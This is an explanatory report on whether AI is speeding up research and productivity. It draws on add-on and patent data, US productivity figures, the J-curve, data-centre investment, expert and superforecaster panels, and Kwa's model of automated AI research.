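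Software is a good place to look first, because programmers can release a product as soon as they finish it. Researchers at the business school INSEAD tracked more than 31,000 add-ons for the Firefox browser, such as ad blockers and grammar checkers, from June 2021 to May 2023. *How to Mine Better Innovation From the AI Gold Rush*, published in INSEAD Knowledge, reports that the number of new add-ons per category rose by 34.4% after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Many newcomers released add-ons, and their ratings were comparable to those of experienced developers.

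But the new add-ons were no more novel than the old ones, and updates to existing add-ons fell by 20%. The researchers compare this to a gold rush, in which people stake new claims and neglect the ones they have. Neglected software accumulates security flaws, so the decline of old products offset some of the gain in new ones.

The result is about how novel the add-ons were, so users may still have got more new ideas in total. If one add-on in ten was novel both before and after, 34% more add-ons means 34% more novel ones, but if the extra add-ons were all imitations, the number of novel ones stayed the same.

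Everybody gained access to ChatGPT at the same time, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes in late 2022. Mozilla, for example, began accepting add-ons in a new format the month ChatGPT launched, which may have prompted some releases. The data also stop six months after the launch, when ChatGPT could write short pieces of code but could not maintain a whole program. Today's agents can do much of that maintenance, so the fall in updates may not have lasted.

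A more recent survey of executives at typical US firms, *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found that AI use was widespread but shallow. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs, as we would expect if AI helps firms develop things that customers want. But the executives perceived larger gains than the measured ones, much as METR's programmers did.

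### What patents can show so far

Early drafts of *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cited the discredited MIT paper on AI in a materials laboratory. Baily and colleagues withdrew the citation and wrote that credible evidence on AI and research efficiency would be a timely contribution.

Baily and colleagues' patent evidence is indirect. The number of AI-related US patents began to climb in 2018 and has stayed about 50% higher since 2019, which they link to the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. But these are mostly patents on AI itself, not on other inventions made with its help. The timing also weakens the link. The patent office usually takes about two years to grant a patent, so inventors had probably applied for many of the 2018 patents before the transformer existed.

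Better evidence will take time because patent applications normally stay secret for 18 months. In December 2026, outsiders can see few applications filed after the middle of 2025, and the strongest research agents came later than that. Researchers who study the newer applications will also have to account for the fact that US firms' patents per unit of research spending were already rising before generative AI arrived.

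### Who counts as the inventor

Patents are also a poor measure of AI's inventions because AI cannot legally be an inventor. Stephen Thaler named an AI system as the inventor on two patent applications, and a US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor. The UK Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in 2023.

People can still patent what they invent with AI. US patent office guidance from November 2025 treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. The person must have conceived the invention, meaning they had a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Under earlier guidance, from February 2024, the person had to have made a significant contribution, a test borrowed from the rules for joint human inventors.

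A chemist who designs a family of molecules and asks AI to rank them should easily qualify as an inventor. It is less clear whether anyone qualifies when a company's AI agents choose the target, design the molecule and hand over a finished result, because a person who only recognises that the result is good may not have conceived it. The patent office normally accepts the inventors an applicant names, so the question may come up only years later, when a competitor challenges the patent in court.

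The risk that a court will cancel a patent could discourage investment. Suppose, for illustration, that testing a molecule costs $100 million and the molecule has a one in ten chance of becoming a drug that earns $1.5 billion under patent. The expected return of $150 million justifies the test. But if there is a 40% chance that a court will cancel the patent, letting cheap copies wipe out the profit, the expected return falls to $90 million and the company drops the molecule. US law reduces the loss a little by keeping generic copies of a new drug off the market for about five years, even without a patent.

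Companies can avoid the problem by keeping scientists involved in the design, even where the agents no longer need them. If an invention is easy to hide, such as a manufacturing process, they can keep it secret instead. A patent has to explain how the invention works, so more secrecy would leave other researchers with less to build on. But if a company publishes an invention it cannot patent, everyone can use it for free, which speeds up further research.

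### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Even without good patent data, economists can ask what kind of growth to expect from generative AI. Baily and colleagues compare it with three older inventions, including the light bulb. Light bulbs made workplaces brighter and safer, and productivity grew faster while firms were installing them. Once every workplace had them, the boost to growth ended, though productivity stayed higher.

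The electric dynamo was a general-purpose technology, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Factories first used electric motors to replace the belts that carried power from a steam engine. Later they rearranged the whole production line, because machines no longer had to stand near the engine. Each change raised productivity again, as the light bulb had, so the boost lasted much longer.

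The compound microscope was an invention of a method of invention, and Cockburn and colleagues put deep learning in the same category. Baily and colleagues expect such tools to raise growth for a sustained period, though the boost from a single improvement fades when beta is above zero. The table uses made-up sizes, with a beta of 3 and normal growth of 1% a year for the microscope.

| Type of invention | Extra growth at first (points a year) | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
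|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light bulb: raises productivity 10% over 20 years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Dynamo: leads to another such gain every 20 years | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Microscope: doubles research efficiency once | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Growth looks identical for the first 20 years in the light bulb and dynamo cases. The microscope case differs in theory, but in practice its boost would arrive late and gradually because new ideas take time to reach users. A few years of growth figures therefore aren't enough to tell the three apart.

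General-purpose technologies and methods of invention should also raise productivity in different industries. A general-purpose technology raises productivity in the firms that use it, so the industries that adopt it fastest should speed up first. The benefits of a method of invention go to whoever buys the resulting products. If AI helps a chemical company design a better battery, the gain may appear in the delivery firms that use the battery. The usual test compares industries by how much they use AI, so it could detect gains from AI as a general-purpose technology but would largely miss gains from AI as a method of invention.

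Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. In support of the second, they point out that it can fill in blurred parts of telescope images, analyse large bodies of text, simulate factories and patients, and draft papers. Scientists made up 0.9% of US employment but accounted for 6.4% of requests to Anthropic's Claude in data from early 2025. Tasks closely tied to discovery, such as modelling a physical system, made up only 0.9% of all requests. These figures are evidence that scientists had adopted the tool, but they don't show that scientists were inventing more with it.

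Adoption was the weak point in the case for generative AI as a general-purpose technology. In September 2025, it was still modest outside large companies and the technology sector. It has since grown quickly, but most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a 2026 paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues).

### Faster productivity growth since 2022

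US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is growing faster than it did in the 2010s. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the newest official figures, which are preliminary and date from 5 November. The table compares them with the figure for the last technology boom from University of Chicago economist Syverson (2026).

| Period | Productivity growth, % a year |
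|---|---|
| 1995 to 2004 | nearly 3.0 |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5 |
| Since late 2019 | 2.2 |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1 |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone, as an annual rate | 3.6 |

The quarterly figure that makes the headlines is too volatile to mean much. The same release revised second-quarter productivity growth from 1.4% to 2.1%. The full-year figure of 2.1% is a better guide, and is also the headline of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Syverson calculates that productivity growth of 2.2% a year instead of 1.5%, sustained for a decade, would leave output per person 7% higher.

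Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab, takes the most optimistic view of recent productivity data. According to Fortune (2026), he estimated in February that productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade. He thinks the economy is moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", in which firms start to benefit from their earlier work on AI.

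His estimate followed a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If output stays the same, fewer workers means higher measured productivity. The 403,000 jobs removed are about a quarter of 1% of US employment, so the revision alone added roughly a quarter of a point. In March the Bureau of Labor Statistics also lowered its estimates of hours worked from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 without changing output. Imas had written in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the gains from AI in individual firms were not yet showing up in national figures, but changed this assessment after the March revisions.

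Productivity growth has not risen further since. It was 2.1% in the latest year, below Brynjolfsson's 2.7% and slightly below the average since late 2019. One year doesn't refute him, but if the gains from AI had only just begun, they should be getting larger.

### Whether AI is the cause

The timing suggests that AI did not start the faster productivity growth. Syverson dates the faster growth to mid-2022, when spending on AI was still small relative to the economy and ChatGPT did not yet exist. Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates as the pandemic eased, and both can raise productivity by moving workers to more productive firms. Carollo and colleagues find that the faster growth mostly began before generative AI spread, and that AI's effect on national productivity still looks small. AI could have taken over as a cause later, and Syverson finds this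 more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts.

Industry data provide some evidence linking AI to faster productivity growth. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) compared US industries from late 2023 to mid-2025. Productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was ten points higher. AI use accounted for about 19% of the variation in growth between industries, but less than 3% of the variation in each industry's contribution to the national pickup, which also depends on the industry's size. Manufacturing used less AI than the information sector but contributed more to the pickup.

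Çakır Melek and Miller also ranked industries by their contribution to productivity growth. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, the strongest contributors, which produce about 36% of output, accounted for the whole gain. Gains from a new technology often start in a few industries, as they did with computers, but a few industries can also do well for unrelated reasons.

Syverson's comparison, which covers a longer period, also finds a positive relationship between AI use and productivity growth, but it is weak enough to be due to chance. The relationship is weak mostly because of retail, where productivity accelerated sharply despite little use of AI. Without retail, it is more than twice as strong, but Syverson warns against dropping an industry because it doesn't fit. Even a strong correlation would not show that AI raises productivity, since fast-growing industries may be quicker to try new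 tools.

### What the data centres explain

Another explanation is that the AI boom raises productivity through construction rather than better work. In the newsletter *Productivity Bite*, incprodmonitor points out that data centres need a lot of capital and few workers, so money spent on them can raise output per hour even if nobody in an office or laboratory gets more done. National accounts also count a building when it goes up, whether or not anyone ends up needing it. Baily and colleagues note that telecoms companies laid so much optical fibre in the 1990s boom that by late 2002 only about a tenth of the long-distance fibre in Europe and North America carried any signal.

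The direct effect of the data-centre boom seems too small to explain the pickup in productivity growth. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model to simulate the US economy with and without the boom. Construction and equipment raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the investment went on imports. Over three years, that adds 0.1 percentage points a year to growth, whereas productivity growth has risen by 0.7 points.

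Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom brings the effect on GDP to 0.6%, but the unemployment rate also falls by about 0.3 percentage points. Roughly half of the extra output therefore came from more people working, which doesn't raise output per hour. Furman stresses that this is one model. It covers only spending, not whatever the data centres add once they are running.

Total factor productivity is another check, because it subtracts the contribution of capital. It should not have sped up if workers were producing more only because the country had more buildings and chips, but Syverson notes that it shows the same pattern as output per hour. So data centres probably explain some of the growth in spending, but not most of the growth in productivity. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) on how to tell investment-led growth from a broader transformation found only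 limited signs of the transformation in output and employment.

### Why a faster loop would not show yet

Computers took decades to affect national productivity. Baily and colleagues note that engineers had the transistor and the basic design of computer systems by the end of the 1940s, but productivity surged some fifty years later. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Fortune (2026) reported in May that commentators now apply his line to AI.

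Part of the delay is real, because firms have to retrain staff and redesign their work, but part of it comes from how statisticians measure output. Suppose each of a firm's 100 workers makes one unit a year, and the firm assigns ten of them to reorganise it around AI. Measured output falls to 90 units, so productivity seems to drop 10%, because the statistics don't count the ten workers' reorganisation work, even though it is valuable. The next year the ten return to their old jobs, and the reorganisation lets every worker make 8% more than before. Output rises to 108 units, so measured productivity jumps 20% in a year.

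Economists call this dip and rebound the productivity J-curve. In earlier work with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, Syverson found that productivity could be understated for well over a decade with other technologies.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of weak productivity figures, but it also makes optimism hard to refute. An optimist can attribute slow growth to firms still investing and fast growth to firms harvesting the returns. In the example, measured growth in the harvest year also overstates the true gain. If Brynjolfsson is right that firms are now in the harvest phase, some of the 2.7% comes from work they did earlier.

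Faster research will take even longer to affect productivity. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 have not led to products, and new drugs need years of trials. If AI had doubled the efficiency of all research in January 2026, and ideas took five years to reach their users, the gain would not appear in productivity statistics before 2031. Economists are debating a productivity acceleration that began in 2022, when AI did hardly any research, so a faster innovation loop cannot have started it. Their dispute is about AI as a tool in ordinary work.

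Even then, the signal would be hard to detect. If productivity growth differs from its trend by about one percentage point in a typical year, it takes around eight years of data to be reasonably sure that the trend has risen by 0.7 points, but the faster growth has lasted a little over four years.

Researchers are therefore looking for measures that respond sooner. In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which cover jobs, economic growth and the adoption of AI. The latest edition, updated on 10 August, includes the Canaries Dashboard, which tracks employment by workers' age and by how exposed their occupation is to AI. The lab runs the dashboard with the research arm of the payroll company ADP.

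Such data could show early on whether firms are hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can do, but not whether discoveries are becoming products faster. Measuring that would require records of when research on each product began and when the product went on sale, compared between firms that used AI in the research and firms that did not.

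## What experts and forecasters expect

Faster research may take years to show up in productivity statistics, so several groups have asked people to forecast its effects. Many of the forecasts made in 2025 and early 2026 can already be compared with events, and those about mathematics and software mostly underestimated progress.

### Eighteen forecasters and a threefold speed-up

In August 2025, METR published the pilot study *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that collects and scores predictions. The study reports the views of 18 people. Eight had experience researching or forecasting AI, and the other ten were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in general forecasting tournaments.

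They estimated the chance that AI progress would become at least three times as fast before 2029. METR measured progress by growth in effective compute, the computing power a developer would need to match a new model using old methods. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and better methods halve the power needed for a given result, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration means that effective compute grows by the same factor in some two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is a demanding test because growth compounds. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years.

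The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters moved to 18%, while the experts stayed at about 20%.

The two groups disagreed much more about the consequences for society. METR asked about four extreme events, including world energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The median expert gave each more than an 18% chance, and the median superforecaster less than 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold acceleration, so they remained far apart. The experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AI could match people at most work. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent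 the extreme outcomes.

METR calls these results only suggestive, since the sample was small and participants' answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

The question stays open until the end of 2028. METR later found that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, but this doesn't settle it because the finding covers only one company and uses benchmark scores instead of effective compute. The last two-year period that could count starts in January 2027. If progress were twice as fast then and sped up steadily, it would have to be four times as fast by the end of 2028 to average three times as fast over the period. That looks more plausible than it did in August 2025. Both groups thought a jump in computing power was an unlikely cause of acceleration, and METR later ruled it out at Anthropic.

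### Forecasts that events overtook

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its respondents include more than 330 experts from computer science, industry, economics and policy, about 60 superforecasters, and a sample of the public. The table compares three of its median expert forecasts with what happened.

| Question | When the panel answered | Median expert forecast | Outcome |
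|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | November to December 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | April to May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem | August to September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 | AI settled two in autumn 2026 |

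The first miss is the least impressive. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, but a reader's comment below it points out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. In the second case, the record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model doubled it before the survey closed, covering most of the progress the panel expected by December.

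The mathematics forecast was the least accurate, and the panel's written reasons help explain why. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind might solve one of the problems within a year and a half. Sceptics mostly ignored the remark or dismissed it as company talk, and many argued that such problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs. Agents from OpenAI, a rival company, settled the Navier–Stokes problem 20 months after Hassabis spoke, close to his estimate. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November also surprised specialists. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

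The panel's low figure for 2027 may still be a good forecast. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, recognizes the solution. The Clay institute waits at least two years after publication, so a solution from September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028. Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Clay institute has not decided whether the Riemann proof can win its prize, and its president says the rules date from before AI.

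All three forecasts concern work that a computer can check, so they are a poor reason to raise forecasts for other fields by the same amount. The panel's median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 5% of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040, though nobody can score those forecasts yet. The more cautious experts noted that approval usually takes over ten years.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's experts who answered both surveys raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where 8 stands for a technology like electricity. They were also asked about artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as AI that beats nine in ten professionals at almost all desk work, at no more than five times the cost. Their median forecast for its arrival was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which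 the median expert thought 80% likely. Counting the chance that it doesn't, the overall probability passes 50% around 2057.

### Growth and health if AI advances quickly

Economists expect less economic growth from AI than AI researchers do, even when both groups assume the same technical progress. *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, an Economist article carried by the Hindustan Times, describes a survey in which Basil Halperin and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that by 2030 AI could compete with or surpass the cleverest humans. Under that assumption, the median academic economist expected the US economy to grow 3.5% a year in 2050, and the median AI researcher expected 5.3%. The economy would double in about 20 years at the first rate and 13 at the second.

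The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a similar answer in June and July 2026. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected rich countries to grow 5% a year in 2050 if AI advances rapidly, compared with about 2% recently. That would be a very large change, but far below the explosive growth in some of the models. The experts gave a one in ten chance of growth of at least 10%, which is close to the rate Jones and Tonetti project if all machines improve as fast as computers did.

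Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert on the panel expected 1.65 million such deaths in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. But many forecasters doubted that new AI-discovered treatments would be the main cause of any near-term fall, because poverty and weak health systems keep people from getting the treatments that already exist. Some thought AI could help more by reducing poverty.

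### Kwa's model of automated AI research

Surveys rarely record the calculations behind people's answers, but readers can recalculate the forecast in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by Thomas Kwa. Kwa simplified a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, from 33 parameters to eight. In the larger model, changing a single parameter could move the predicted date of a fully automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Its developers say in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that many of its values are intuitive guesses.

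Kwa's model works as a loop:

1. Multiply the amount of computing power by the efficiency of the software to get effective compute. Kwa starts with computing power growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold.
2. Effective compute determines what share of AI research tasks AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.
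3. People concentrate on the tasks that are left. When AI does half of them, people can put twice as much effort into each remaining task, and at 99% they can put in 100 times as much.
4. That effort and the available computing power produce research, which improves the software, with diminishing returns given by beta. Better software raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

In symbols, the third and fourth steps are:

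research output = (human labour ÷ share of tasks not automated)^a × (computing power)^c

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the forecast. If AI did a third of the tasks in January 2026, it did one task for every two that people did. To reach 99%, it must do 99 for every one that people do, a ratio 198 times higher. In the middle of Kwa's range, 13-fold annual growth in effective compute multiplies the ratio by about 2.5 each year, so AI would reach 99% in nearly six years, in late 2031. The full model, which varies all the parameters and lets the growth of computing power slow after 2029, gives a median date of 2032.

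The date of 99% automation depends most on how easily better AI turns into more automation. Kwa assumes effective compute must grow 4.5- to 67-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. In the rough version, a requirement of 4.5-fold gives 99% automation in early 2029, and 67-fold gives it in 2034. Beta matters almost as much. Kwa lets it range from 0.3 to 1, and a value of 0.9 also gives 2034. Some estimates of software progress collected by Cunningham and colleagues imply a beta above 1, which would make the date later still.

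Kwa also forecasts that research output will be 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, but automation accounts for little of this. With a at 0.2 and c at 0.7, both within Kwa's ranges, raising automation from a third to 99% multiplies research output by about 2.3, while a hundredfold increase in computing power multiplies it by 25. The forecast therefore depends largely on companies continuing to buy chips quickly, with AI researchers adding to the effect.

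Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model, describes the parameter values as educated guesses and puts little weight on the exact date. Nobody can test the model on past data, because AI did almost no AI research before 2025. Several assumptions are deliberately cautious, including that AI never does every task. However, the equation also makes the incautious assumption that extra computing power can make up for scarce researchers without limit.

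### What the measurements did to the forecasts

In the rough version above, AI would have raised a researcher's output about 1.8-fold by July 2026. Kwa's disputed estimate for Anthropic that month is slightly higher, at more than twofold.

METR's October estimate is harder to fit to the model. If AI had raised Anthropic's pace to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be, and *a* is 0.2, AI would have to let researchers put about 14 times as much effort into each remaining task. At 0.35, the highest value Kwa allows, they would still need to put in 4.6 times as much. Either AI contributes less than METR thinks, or it helps in ways the model leaves out, such as choosing better experiments.

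The AI Futures Project accepted METR's estimate and brought its forecast forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the group's own scenario, *AI 2027*. The group forecasts when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Before METR's study, its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. In November, all of the group's forecasters expected it in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

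That is a large revision to base on one uncertain estimate for one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt these would change the conclusion. Comparable data from a second company, shared with METR, would test the 2027 date much better than further modelling.

### The "We Must Act Now" statement

Many economists who make no such forecast still want governments to prepare. On 13 July 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham released a short statement signed by more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. The signatories warn that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Forbes (2026) reported close to 1,800 endorsements by mid-July.

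The statement is evidence of concern among economists, but it doesn't measure anything. Its main claims use "may" and "could", so someone who thinks a transformation is only 10% likely could sign it. Daron Acemoglu signed it, although a 2024 paper of his implied modest productivity gains from AI. Cunningham compared the situation to driving in fog, and Lichtenberg (2026) notes that the statement doesn't claim to have answers. The statement recommends policies to help people adapt, as well as more research on the economics of AI.

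### Why the groups disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how questions are worded. The pilot's participants interpreted "a threefold acceleration" differently, and forecasters who knew the Clay institute's two-year rule were answering a different question from those who didn't. A forecast of when most panellists will agree that general intelligence exists also depends on how quickly they change their minds.

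People also disagree about how much bottlenecks matter. For 2027, Mayland expected self-driving cars to provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips, while the median expert expected 7.3%. Mayland compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to deal with one city and one regulator after another. Economists who study how slowly past technologies spread reason similarly. Researchers at AI companies deal with fewer regulators in their own work. The bottlenecks they named in interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* were computing power for large experiments, the collection of real-world data and the time experiments take to run.

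*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) finds that its panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. Access to unreleased models probably widens this gap, since the executives see new models months before the panel does. They also have products to sell, but private evidence has persuaded people who don't, such as METR's staff, who changed their minds at Anthropic.

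Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Even if better information led all the experts to the same central view, about half of the spread would remain.

### What forecasts can add to measurements

Forecasts can show which measurement is worth making next. The pilot suggests that a good test of AI on month-long research projects would resolve much of the disagreement about acceleration. But both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks. Forecasts can also cover outcomes that nobody can measure yet, such as deaths from malaria in 2050.

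Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a forecast conditional on rapid AI progress does not isolate the effect of that progress. AI may be more likely to advance rapidly in a world that is already rich and stable enough to pay for the chips, and such a world would also have fewer malaria deaths for other reasons. The 1.1 million fewer deaths a year that the panel associates with rapid progress could therefore overstate AI's own effect.

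AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to the same article. Researchers could ask them a long list of questions every week, instead of waiting months for a panel whose answers may be out of date before the survey closes. But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The institute is now preparing a new test.
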